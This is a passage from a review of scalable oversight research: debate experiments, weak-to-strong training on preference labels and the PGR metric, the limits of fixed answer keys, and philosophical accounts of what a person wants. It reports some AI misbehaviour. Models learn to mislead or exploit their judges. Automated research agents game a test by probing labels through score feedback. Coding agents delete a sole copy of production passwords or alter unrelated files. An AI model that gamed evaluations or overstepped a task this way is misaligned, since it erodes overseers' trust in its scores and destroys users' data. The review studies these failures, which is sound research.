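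Carro and colleagues tied the general belief more closely to the specific question. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, so that a person with a mistaken general belief would be drawn to the false statement. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. The researchers aimed for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief, and each judge saw only one debate.

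Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while the accuracy of those who heard a consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is encouraging for debate, but the two groups started at different accuracies. If the debate had confused its judges so badly that they all guessed at random, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. More than half of the improvement could therefore have happened without anyone learning anything. Random guessing would not have raised the consultancy group's accuracy, which was already near 50%.

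Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as the benefit carrying over, but the change was not statistically significant. Their best result came from a weighted vote among several people, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among judges was riskier because, in groups of similar judges, people in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer than to correct a wrong one.

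Both studies give some reason to think that debate can help people with opinions assess factual claims. Neither study's scoring took the judges' values into account. People disagree about COVID-19 partly because they weigh freedom against safety differently, and labeling a claim that one mask filters better than another as true or false can't settle that disagreement.

### Approval without accuracy

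RLHF can reward a model for misleading the people who evaluate it, and Julian Michael said in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this is already well documented.

Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive without training a model, by having them write more versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing one. The consultants convinced the judge more often, but the judge became less accurate because the selection helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. In debates, the same selection made judges more accurate. Persuasiveness improved in both settings, so a researcher measuring only that would have needed the answer key to notice that judges were becoming less accurate in consultancy.

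According to the talk, the consultancy half of this result has a weakness because the judge model believed the consultant about 90% of the time. In a follow-up study led by Samuel Arnesen, researchers trained a better-calibrated judge and a model to debate. Debate was still the only protocol under which a stronger model made the judge significantly more accurate.

Kenton and colleagues let the AI system choose which answer to defend, as an ordinary assistant would. A lone consultant convinced the judge just as easily when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the correct one. Training on those verdicts would risk reinforcing the system's existing mistakes. When an opponent argued back, judges were much better at spotting a wrong choice but slightly less likely to accept a correct one.

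Their experiments tested only how well judges did, and they left training for later work. Carro and colleagues describe two 2026 studies that trained models through debate. In one, debaters trained with a weaker model as judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The other found that training with debate led to less reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a model is scored) than standard training on another model's feedback.

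These failures would be hard to recognise without an answer key. If the finance director approves 60% of an assistant's summaries in January and 80% in June, the assistant may have learned either what she needs or what she will approve when she is too busy to check carefully.

### Questions without a definite answer

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) prove guarantees for a person questioning a single AI system, much as in consultancy. The person accepts a claim only after it has passed enough checks. In one example, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts by comparing randomly chosen requirements with fixed records. If there are 50 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them, each check has at least a 1 in 50 chance of finding the problem, whatever the AI system argues. Zhang and colleagues limit their model, and therefore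 their proofs, to statements that are definitely true or false.

Even reading-comprehension questions don't always have a clearly correct answer. After each of their debates, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters how well the story supported the official answer. The debaters rated about 10% of the questions as completely arguable. A faulty question was also a factor in 13% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. To deal with this, the researchers told everyone to aim for the answer the question writer had marked as correct, so debates over ambiguous questions turned into arguments about what the writer had probably meant.

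Michael and colleagues explain that this wouldn't work for a system in everyday use, because the right reading of an ambiguous question would then depend on the judge's situation, her reasons for asking and her values. The debaters would have to know these already, work them out from what she says, or ask her. The researchers also warn that a debater might persuade the judge to accept a framing of the question that goes against her interests.

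For example, a company's finance director might ask whether a warehouse is too expensive. One debater persuades her to compare its cost per delivery with that of the company's other warehouses, and wins with accurate figures. But she needed to know whether the company could afford the lease next year. If an experiment scored only the cost comparison, her verdict would count as correct.

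## Weak-to-strong training on human preference labels

Some weak-to-strong experiments use human preference labels as their answer key, which makes them the main exception to the practice of testing oversight on facts. Each label records which of two responses to the same request a human annotator preferred. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's responses during RLHF. An experiment on preference labels therefore tests something much closer to what people want than a question about a stolen letter does.

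### Three models and one ratio

Burns and colleagues trained the weak teacher and the strong student on separate halves of the data. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares their test scores with the ceiling, which is the score of the same strong model trained on correct labels:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling 90% and the student 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of zero, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

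With preference labels, the correct answer is whichever one the annotator chose. If the annotator preferred the shorter of two summaries, a reward model is correct when it scores the shorter one higher. Random guessing is correct half the time. A PGR of 100% means the student predicts annotators' choices as well as a model trained directly on those choices.

### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The preference labels came from OpenAI's unpublished data for training ChatGPT's reward models.

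| Task | Answer key | PGR with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Dataset labels | Over 20% even with very weak teachers; often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and strongest student |
| Chess puzzles | Best first move | Near zero with the weakest teachers; over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one |
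| ChatGPT preferences | Annotators' choices | About 10%; almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the ratings, which added about 10–20% |

Weak-to-strong training worked worst on predicting human preferences, the task closest to what overseers want. Burns and colleagues plot accuracies between about 60% and 72% for this task, so recovering 10% of the gap adds roughly one point of accuracy at most. Using a chain of teachers, which helped with chess, did not improve the results for preferences. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, because it began copying the teacher's mistakes.

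Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may not clearly represent which response an annotator would prefer, so the teacher's labels have little existing knowledge to elicit. Extra training on the conversations helped, which fits this explanation, but they still list the difference between the language tasks and the preference task as an open question.

Four of the 22 language datasets consist of moral questions, so their labels also record human judgement. Burns and colleagues withheld the dataset names in their detailed results, so a reader can't tell whether the results for these four were closer to those for the other language tasks or to those for the ChatGPT preferences.

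### What the automated researchers achieved

The Claude agents raised PGR from 23% to 97% on chat preferences. Wen and colleagues used far smaller models than the 2023 experiments did, with a teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of four billion, so the improvement on the 2023 results may be smaller than it looks. The training labels and half of the test data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public collections of preference data. The other half came from the reward-model benchmarks RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, to check whether the student could handle unfamiliar data.

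One of the agents' methods, which reached 78%, shows where the improvement came from. It first prompts the untrained strong model to choose the better response, using several phrasings and both orders. It then estimates the probability that each of the teacher's labels is wrong, based on the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model chose the same response. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method repeats the correction twice using the student's predictions. This can work only if the strong model can already predict annotators' preferences fairly well.

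The 97% figure is probably too high. The agents had unlimited submissions, so they were choosing methods by their scores on the test itself. Some trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. Agents also discovered that they could work out the correct label by changing one prediction and checking whether the PGR went up. Wen and colleagues conclude that researchers should test the agents' methods on data the agents have never had access to.

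Anthropic reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on coding. The best method's results are encouraging, but both tasks were again scored on correctness, so they don't show that the method works on other people's preferences.

The other trial, which did use preferences, applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and comparisons of how helpful responses were. Accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as the one that reached 78%, so the method with a PGR of 97% remains untested at that scale.

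Wen and colleagues explain that Sonnet 4's own guesses about which response people preferred were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect their prompting was at fault, because they had the model answer only "A" or "B" without reasoning first. They may be right, but so far the method has worked only with small models and public datasets.

### When the gap is small

PGR divides by the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling, so it becomes unstable when that gap is small. In an invented example, the weak teacher predicts 68% of annotators' choices and the ceiling predicts 70%. A student at 69% has a PGR of 50%, and a student at 71% has a PGR of 150%. Each point of accuracy moves PGR by 50 points, compared with about 3 if the gap were 30 points.

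On a test of 1,000 pairs, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. An error of that size in the student's score alone would shift PGR by about 70 points in the first case, where the gap is 2 points, and by about 5 in the second. Some of the error cancels if all three models take the same test, but PGR is still hard to measure when the gap is so small.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, had this problem with real data. They trained weak-to-strong reward models on six preference datasets with two pairs of models. In all twelve combinations, the gap between teacher and ceiling was less than 6 points, and in four it was less than 1. The table shows the most extreme case, in which a small Qwen model taught a larger one using PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of choices between safer and less safe responses. The last column compares each model with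 the teacher on another harmlessness dataset, from Anthropic.

| Model | Accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF | PGR | Points above or below the teacher on Anthropic's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 87.97% | 0% | 0 |
| Ceiling | 88.05% | 100% | +0.95 |
| Student, plain training | 88.79% | 1,025% | +1.35 |
| Student, rewarded for confidence | 89.20% | 1,538% | −0.39 |
| Student, ANCHOR | 90.18% | about 2,760% | +1.43 |
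| Student, SEAM | 91.33% | 4,200% | −8.49 |

ANCHOR, the researchers' own method, penalises the student when its internal representations drift far from those of the original model. In SEAM, an earlier method, the strong model writes reasons for each choice and the weak model makes the final decision.

The test contained 1,222 pairs, so the gap of 0.08 points between teacher and ceiling is about one pair. Each model's accuracy varied by nearly half a point between runs, several times the size of the gap. A PGR of 4,200% means the student was 3.36 points more accurate than its teacher. The same student did far worse than its teacher on Anthropic's data, so the model with the highest PGR in the table also transferred worst. Le and colleagues report PGR only to allow comparison with earlier work and base their conclusions on differences in accuracy.

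A student can beat even a ceiling model trained on the annotators' own choices, possibly because the teacher's labels are probabilities. The student can learn from them that a pair was a close call, whereas the annotators' labels make every choice look equally decisive.

Disagreement among annotators makes small gaps between teacher and ceiling more likely. Suppose a teacher, a student and a ceiling match the majority's view 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, but a quarter of the test labels, chosen at random, come from people who disagreed with the majority. The measured accuracies become 55%, 62.5% and 70%. The PGR is still 50%, but the gap between teacher and ceiling has halved, so an error of one point in the student's measured accuracy changes the PGR twice as much.

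Random disagreement of this kind adds noise to PGR without lowering it on average. Systematic differences are harder to handle. If one project's annotators tend to like long answers, a student can learn to prefer them, score well on that project's test, and then fail when other people choose.

### Training on one set of preferences and testing on another

Le and colleagues tested for this by training each student on one dataset and testing it on others meant to measure the same quality. Three datasets concerned helpfulness and three harmlessness. The labels in UltraFeedback, one of the helpfulness datasets, come from GPT-4's evaluations rather than from people.

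A Llama student that learned from a weak teacher on HelpSteer3 was right 75.7% of the time on HelpSteer3 but only 54.4% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness data, not much better than guessing. The weak teacher accounts for only part of that low score, because the same Llama model scored 61.0% on Anthropic's data when it learned from HelpSteer3's own labels, compared with 72.6% for a model trained on Anthropic's labels.

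Averaged over all the combinations, students with plain weak-to-strong training fell 6.37 points short of a strong model trained directly on the dataset used for the test. Le and colleagues split this shortfall into two parts:

- 5.22 points came from moving between datasets, and remained even when the strong model learned from the original labels;
- 1.15 points came from replacing those labels with a weak teacher's.

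ANCHOR cut the part of the shortfall caused by the weak teacher to 0.23 points, so a better training method can remove most of that damage. But about four-fifths of the shortfall had another cause, which PGR doesn't capture because it measures only how well a student makes up for its teacher's weakness.

The datasets differ in their requests, responses and labelling instructions, and in who labelled them, so the results don't establish that the annotators simply wanted different things. The preferred response averages 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Le and colleagues say they can't separate these causes. Their results do show that a model can learn one dataset's version of "helpful" well and still be a poor guide to another's.

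A reward model's accuracy on a public dataset is therefore weak evidence about whether it would rank summaries of the finance director's report as she would. Her preferences are effectively another dataset, because she has her own kinds of request and her own reasons for preferring one summary to another.

### Users who want different things

Two people can also make similar requests and need different responses. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can adjust to this. For each of 1,097 tasks, they had language models write four responses that differed in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. A language model then read all four and wrote a separate request for each, designed so that only that response fit well. For example, one request for a definition of armed robbery asked for precise legal language, and another asked for an explanation suitable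 for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. Given the right response and one other, the best model scored the right one higher 69.97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models had to pick the right response out of four, the best result was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The reward models were also sensitive to wording. Zhou and Li wrote three versions of each request with the same meaning. The model that did best at choosing among four responses ranked them identically for all three versions only 16.34% of the time. The model that did best on pairs did so 57.95% of the time.

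These requests should have been easier than the director's, because each was written to reveal what the user needed. The director's request, "Shorten this report for me", leaves out both the board meeting and the cost table. If a reward model can't reliably distinguish a legal definition from a talk for teenagers when the request makes the difference clear, it is unlikely to do better when the request doesn't state its purpose.

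The test is artificial, though. Language models wrote the requests and the responses, and the researchers checked only a fifth of the tasks by hand. The preferences concern style, and no real user confirmed that the supposedly wrong responses would have disappointed them. The results are stronger evidence that reward models miss clear cues than that they fail real users half the time.

Zhou and Li criticize most reward model benchmarks, including RM-Bench and the original RewardBench, for assuming that everyone wants the same thing, and they designed RMGAP in response. Wen and colleagues used RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 to check whether the agents' methods worked on unfamiliar data. A high PGR on these benchmarks is weak evidence that the student could serve two users with different needs.

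### What a preference label records

A preference dataset is a list of triples, each containing a request, the response that an annotator preferred and the response that the annotator rejected. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what a model can learn from such a list. For a request x and two responses y and y′, it is the probability that y wins:

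ω(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)]

Here P(x, y, y′) is how often the data contain request x with y preferred to y′. The formula has no term for who the annotator was or who made the request.

Suppose that 100 annotators compare a one-page and a three-page summary written in response to "Shorten this report for me", and 60 choose the one-page summary. The probability that an annotator prefers it is 0.6, whether all 100 have strong preferences or barely care. A student model trying to predict these choices can do no better than always picking the one-page summary. It will be right 60% of the time, but wrong about every user who needs three pages.

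Reward models usually turn these probabilities into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance that one response beats another depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

In the example, the one-page summary would score about 0.41 higher, since σ(0.41) is about 0.6. Pukdee and colleagues prove that standard training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the probabilities in the data, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often.

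Even the best-fitting scores can be useless. For example, three equally large groups of annotators might compare a brief summary, a detailed one and a bulleted one. From best to worst, the first group ranks them brief, detailed, bulleted; the second, detailed, bulleted, brief; and the third, bulleted, brief, detailed. Two-thirds of the annotators then prefer brief to detailed, two-thirds detailed to bulleted, and two-thirds bulleted to brief. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If each pair appears equally often, the best fit gives all three summaries the same score, even though every annotator had a clear ranking.

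Researchers can lose information about disagreement before training starts. Le and colleagues removed pairs in which both responses had the same rating, because a tie gives no clear preference. This is sensible for training a reward model, but it removes cases in which raters found the responses about equally good.

The annotator is also usually not the person who made the request. If the director had written "one page for Thursday's board meeting, and keep the cost table", an annotator could judge the summaries by her stated purpose. Without those details, the annotator has to guess what she needs or use their own taste, and the label looks the same either way.

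Pooled labels are still some evidence of what she wants. If 95 of 100 annotators reject a summary that turns a loss into a profit, she would almost certainly reject it too. If 60 of 100 prefer one page to three, and nothing else is known about her, there is perhaps a 60% chance that she does too, assuming her situation is typical of the ones the annotators had in mind. The labels are more informative about faults that nearly everyone objects to than about choices that depend on the user's purpose.

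An answer key made of annotators' choices also counts their mistakes as correct. Suppose an annotator prefers a fluent summary because they didn't notice that one of its figures was wrong. A student that predicts this choice gets credit for it. Burns and colleagues worry that future models, having learned from so much human writing, will be very good at predicting what their overseers will say, including their errors. Copying those errors would lower the student's PGR on a factual task, but would raise it on a preference task if the annotators behind the answer key tend to make the same errors.

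Experimenters could record who made each choice and why, then test whether a model predicts one person's choices instead of the crowd's. This would separate disagreement from indifference, although one person may choose differently on another day. It would measure whether a model can work out the director's intention only if she made the choices herself, for a report she needed shortened.

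## What a fixed answer key cannot detect

Neither pooled preference labels nor the answer keys in debate and sandwiching experiments record what the person making a request wanted. This does no harm in the stolen letter example, but it matters when two people use the same words and need different answers. In that case, a key with one answer can't distinguish a system that works out what each person wants from one that never tries.

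### The argument

Call the request u, the relevant facts s, the person's intention θ and the system's answer a. When the finance director says "Shorten this report for me", u is those five words, s includes the contents of the report, and θ is what she wants done with it. Two functions then matter:

- k(u, s) is the answer in the key;
- w(u, s, θ) is the answer the person wants.

A fixed answer key gives an answer, k(u, s), that depends only on the request u and the facts s. A system's score is the share of requests for which its answer a equals k(u, s). The person who made the request cares whether a equals the answer they want, w(u, s, θ), which also depends on θ.

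A system that always answers k(u, s) gets a perfect score without using θ, so no other system can beat it, even one that has perfect information about what each person wants. On a factual question, the wanted answer w is the same for every θ, so a system that tracks intentions and one that ignores them can give the same answers and get the same score. When w changes with θ, the system that tracks intentions loses a mark whenever someone wants an answer that isn't in the key.

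A system that does well on story questions might also understand its users' intentions, but its score doesn't measure that.

An intention also needn't cover every detail. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call a request ambiguous when it has more than one valid answer. They represent the user's intention as a set of preferences that narrows the answers to one. For open-ended requests, they include only the preferences the user cares about and accept any reasonable assumption about the rest.

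### One hundred requests

In an invented example, 100 people say "Shorten this report." Of these, 70 want it on one page, and 30 want only the repetition removed. The experimenter assumes "shorten" means one page and writes the key accordingly. The table compares three systems that all edit competently.

| System | Key fixed to one page | Key that accepts either version | What the 100 people wanted |
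|---|---|---|---|
| Always cuts to one page | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Always removes repetition | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Finds out what each person wants | 70% | 100% | 100% |

With the fixed key, the system that satisfies everyone scores 30 points lower than the one that fails 30 people. A developer who used this key for training would teach the better system to ignore those 30 people.

Accepting either version removes the unfairness, but then all three systems get full marks. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) scores answers to ambiguous questions both against one randomly chosen intention and against any possible intention. It treats the any-intention score as an upper bound that ignores ambiguity.

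Scoring each answer against what that person wanted isn't enough, because the system also needs some way to find out what they wanted. The 30 people might have mentioned the repetition in an earlier message, or might explain it if asked. If the system sees only "Shorten this report" and can't ask questions, it can't expect to do better than 70%. A test of intent tracking therefore has to vary θ while keeping u and s the same, and give the system some evidence about θ. An experimenter might hope to do this by listing each person's intention among the facts, but whether an intention is that kind of fact is a separate question.

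### The same answers scored against two keys

*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) reports a real comparison of this kind. The researchers collected 173 questions about company filings, each with two correct answers depending on how one reads the question. For example, Meta's operating income for 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment. The default reading is the one a non-expert would assume, and the intended reading is the one the simulated user has in mind. The researchers then scored the same answers against both readings.

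| System | Matches the default reading | Matches the intended reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, searching the filings | 37.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5, searching the filings | 10.4% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5, searching and asking the user questions | 12.1% | 20.2% |

A benchmark that used the default readings as its answer key would have ranked GPT-4o far above GPT-5 with questions, but GPT-5 with questions scores higher on the intended readings. Asking questions raised GPT-5's score by 13.8 points on the intended readings and 1.7 points on the default ones, so the default key would also have hidden most of the benefit of asking.

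The size of these differences probably doesn't carry over to ordinary financial questions. While building the benchmark, the researchers discarded any question that a model without the hidden context answered as intended in at least two of ten attempts, which lowers the intended scores. Some of the default readings are also debatable. In the Meta example, the default is the Family of Apps figure, although many non-experts would surely assume the question was about the whole company. The researchers also report both scores for only three models, and one of them, GPT-5-mini, hardly ever matched either reading.

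The researchers also tested whether people writing a normal benchmark would record the default reading. Five annotators saw each question and the passage from the filing, but not the hidden context. They recorded the default reading 66% of the time and the intended one 34%, and fewer than 8% reported noticing a second defensible answer. An ordinary key would therefore mix the two readings. GPT-4o would have scored about 28% on such a key if the annotators' choices were independent of its answers, more than twice its score on the intended readings.

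### What goes untested

A fixed answer key leaves at least six abilities untested: resolving ambiguity, respecting unstated limits, weighing competing aims, noticing when overseers change their minds, asking when unsure, and leaving the choice to them.

The 100 requests require a system to resolve ambiguity. In an example from Dutta and colleagues, a user asks about the performance of senior employees. "Senior" could refer to age, rank or joining date, and each gives a different correct list. If the key contains only the list by rank, a system can get full marks by always assuming rank.

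People often leave limits unstated because they don't think to mention what should stay the same. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) connects this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI about specifying what an action should leave unchanged. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user asking for a folder to be tidied. The folder contains two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four coding agents shown deleted the passwords. A test that only checked whether the junk was gone would have passed them.

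Stating the limits in the request can hide the problem. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios when the prompt didn't list what it was allowed to do, and in none when it did. The list moves part of θ into u, so the test measures whether the agent follows a written rule rather than whether it can infer one.

Researchers can test some unstated limits with a fixed key if it covers side effects as well as the task. Qu and colleagues do this, and *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) also checks for changes nobody asked for, finding that coding agents altered unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks. This works because nearly everyone would object to losing their only copy of a password. If one user wanted old passwords destroyed for security and another wanted them kept, a fixed key could not fit both, as with the shortened report.

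Competing aims are harder to put in an answer key. Suppose the director wants her report on one page, with the full cost table, in type large enough for a board member with poor eyesight, but she can have only two of the three. A program can check each of these, but which one to give up depends on who is coming to the meeting and what they will ask about.

People also change their minds partway through a task. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) took tasks with existing graders, such as programming and mathematics, and turned them into conversations in which a simulated user revised or withdrew requirements before arriving at the original task. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59.2% of 125 tasks when it received the final requirements at once, but only 18.4% in the conversations with the most revisions. All eight models tested did worse with revisions. Length alone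 didn't cause the drop. In a separate comparison, the average score was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in long conversations without revisions, and 0.469 in equally long conversations with them. The test is deliberately harsh, because the researchers kept a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade. Still, an ordinary benchmark would report only the 59.2% score, and nobody could have predicted the drop from that.

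An unsure system can ask for clarification, but many tests give no credit for a good question. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents vague instructions about software infrastructure, such as to act on "the old one" when several things matched. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where agents acted, depending on the agent, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. If a test counted only completed tasks, a sensible question would count as a failure. Ji and colleagues record questions, refusals and postponements separately.

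Asking about everything also causes problems. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer ambiguous general-knowledge questions for a simulated user who corrected its wrong assumptions. Without special instructions, it averaged 0.81 wrong assumptions and 0.12 repeated questions per conversation. When told to ask whenever it noticed ambiguity, it averaged only 0.28 wrong assumptions but 1.83 repeated questions, and the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2. Final accuracy fell only from 63.5% to 59.8%, so a count of correct answers would have hidden most of the difference between a model that guesses and one that pesters the user.

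Sometimes the right response is to leave the decision to the person who asked. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that when a question depends on disagreement between people, a system can choose something reasonable on either view or fall back on further human deliberation. If a director asks which of two offices to close, an assistant could set out the costs and the effects on staff and tell her that the choice is hers. In a two-option test whose key lists the cheaper office, that response would be scored as wrong because it names neither office.

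### Facts and preferences in the holiday debate

The holiday debate between Alaska and Bali mixes factual claims with claims about the judge. Irving and Askell's version has one exchange about the passport and another about the weather. The table sorts the main claims from both exchanges and two from a larger diagram of possible arguments.

| Claim | What an outside key could settle | What depends on the traveller |
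|---|---|---|
| Her passport won't arrive in time | How long a passport takes | Nothing, once she has chosen the dates |
| Expedited service takes two weeks | The whole claim | Nothing |
| It's January | The whole claim | Nothing |
| Bali is way too hot | The temperature in Bali | How much heat is too much |
| Alaska is pleasantly warm in the summer | The temperature in Alaska | Whether she would find it pleasant |
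| "That costs too much" | The price | What else she would do with the money |
| She prefers too hot to too cold | Nothing | The whole claim |
| She hates jet lag | Nothing | The whole claim |

An experimenter could look up passport times and temperatures before meeting any traveller. For the last two rows, the experimenter would have nothing to look up without knowing who is travelling. The three claims in between illustrate the warning in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that judgements of better and worse have both factual and value-laden parts.

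A purely factual claim can support different answers for different people. The weather debate ends when the debater for Bali points out that it's January, so Alaska's warm summers are irrelevant. That settles the question for a traveller who prefers heat, but it's a reason to choose Alaska for one who wants snow. Checking the month against an answer key wouldn't show where either of them should go.

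The example also takes part of the problem for granted. In the original version, Irving and colleagues argue that perfect play will find the best destination if the judge can already rank any two destinations. In the 2019 version, the assistant starts with knowledge of people's values, and the debate supplies facts the traveller lacks, such as the existence of the expedited service. So experiments with factual keys test what debate is supposed to add here, but not whether the assistant knows the traveller's values or whether the traveller can rank the destinations reliably.

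When a debater tells the traveller what she prefers, she can reject the claim if it's wrong, a check that neither an outside answer key nor a hired judge reading about an imaginary traveller can provide. But she may misremember how much she enjoyed her last beach holiday, and a persuasive debater might change what she wants instead of reporting it.

### What factual tests still contribute

An overseer who believes something false can't direct a system well, even if she knows exactly what she wants. If a debate convinces the traveller that an expedited passport takes two weeks when it takes eight, she books a trip to Bali and can't go. Her preferences were fine, but she chose w(u, ŝ, θ), where ŝ is what she believed about the world, when she needed w(u, s, θ).

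A protocol that often leaves judges with false beliefs would cause mistakes like this wherever the choice depends on facts the overseer can't check herself. For those choices, doing well on factual tests may be necessary, but it isn't sufficient. A debate might give the traveller accurate information about passports, prices and temperatures, and the assistant might still book two weeks away when she wanted a long weekend. Defenders of these experiments can argue that checking facts is the harder half of oversight, and if so, it makes sense to test that half first.

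Factual tests are therefore more informative when a protocol fails them than when it passes. If judges often pick the wrong answer about a stolen letter after hearing a debate, we have little reason to trust the same kind of debate about a holiday or a budget. If they pick the right answer, the protocol has passed a necessary test but could still fail on those other questions.

Some value-laden questions have a partial answer key. Irving and Askell propose debates about whether to call back a job applicant, using a study in which researchers sent employers the same résumés under different names. Nobody knows which applicants deserve a call, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter. An experimenter can change only the name and see whether the judge's verdict changes. This could reveal a biased judge, but a judge who ignored the names might still call back people the employer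 doesn't want.

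## Are questions about what an overseer wants factual questions about the overseer?

A fixed answer key doesn't work for the finance director because it leaves out what she wants. But what she wants may be a fact, and a judge could perhaps get help finding it out, as with the stolen letter. This view is a kind of reductionism, because it reduces questions about what someone wants to factual questions about that person. If it is right, oversight experiments have the right design and only need different questions.

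The reductionist counts the intention θ as one of the facts s. The wanted answer w(u, s, θ) then depends only on the request u and this longer list of facts, so an answer key can record it. The key needs a separate entry for each of the 100 people who say "Shorten this report", rather than one entry for all of them.

Whether we can treat a question about what an overseer wants as a factual question about the overseer depends on how much a want is like a theft. Suppose a nephew stole a letter. He took it before anyone asked about it, he is the thief however the experimenter words the question, and a judge who chooses the cook doesn't make the cook guilty. An answer key relies on the answer being fixed in all three ways.

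### The case for yes

Wants are psychological states, and people can be right or wrong about them. The director already wanted the cost table kept before the assistant started writing. If her deputy thought she didn't, he would be mistaken. She can also be mistaken about what she wants. She might think she wants a detailed summary, then find that she doesn't when she sees one. The question "Would she approve of this summary?" also has an answer, which an experimenter can find by showing her the summary.

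An experiment on what an overseer wants could follow the usual design. Suppose she picks one of two summaries and the experimenter keeps her choice secret. Two AI systems read five years of her emails and argue about which summary she picked, and the judge is a new colleague who barely knows her. One system quotes a message complaining about a missing table, and the other quotes a later message saying that tables belong in an appendix. Her choice is the answer key, the AI systems know more about her than the judge does, the debate is the protocol, and the judge's accuracy is the score.

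*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* leans toward this view. Irving and Askell write that when bias or ignorance stops someone from giving the right answer, the right answer is still a meaningful concept. They also suggest that people may answer more accurately if asked which option they prefer in light of a particular argument, which assumes there is a fact their answers can get right or wrong.

The email experiment works because the overseer is the colleague, not the director. The correct answer doesn't depend on what the colleague wants, so for him the question is an ordinary factual one. The experiment usefully tests whether a debate can inform one person about another's wishes, but the director would be in a different position as overseer.

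Predicting what the overseer would approve also isn't enough to establish what she wants, because she would approve a summary that turned a loss into a profit if she didn't notice the mistake. A reductionist therefore needs to say what she would approve if she knew the relevant facts.

### What a fully informed director would want

The philosopher Peter Railton gave an influential account of this kind in 1986. He defined what is good for a person as whatever that person would want themselves to want if they considered their present situation with full and vivid information about it and themselves, and made no errors in reasoning.

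The words "want themselves to want" matter because a fully informed director would already know what the report says and would have no use for a summary. Railton's account concerns what she would want for her actual self, who hasn't had time to read the report.

This works well for the director's methods section, which she would keep if she knew about the attack board members were planning. She would still want to get the report through the board, and the new information would only correct her view of how to do it. Anyone who knows about the planned attack can predict her answer, then check the prediction by telling her about it.

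Full information is a much stronger condition than knowing one more fact about a meeting. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. One of his reasons, which Murphy (1999) quotes, is that the limitations these accounts remove help shape how people value things. The director likes short summaries because her time and attention are limited. A version of her without those limits could still advise her, but would have to judge how much the limits matter without having them.

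Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices between very different lives, such as a religious life and a secular one. Each life would give the person different desires and aversions, so it is unclear which desires should settle the comparison. Someone could imagine living both lives in turn, but the first might affect how they experienced the second. Even if they forgot the first life before starting the second, they would still need a point of view from which to compare the two afterwards.

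It's also unclear how the person should become informed. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, notes that people might end up with different values depending on the order in which they learned things. He imagines a novel that contains no false statements but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Before reading it, an altruist would call this brainwashing, but afterward they would think the novel had shown them something important. Loeb (1995) raises a related objection to theories like Railton's. These theories are attractive because informed desires seem better than uninformed ones, but Loeb argues that the theories lose this advantage because they are only about which desires the information would cause.

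Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right process:

- Full information alone doesn't settle how to resolve conflicts between values.
- The person's actual views about how to reflect may conflict with each other, or be mistaken.
- The views they would have after reflecting can't settle it without circularity, much as a group can't choose the best voting procedure by using the best voting procedure.

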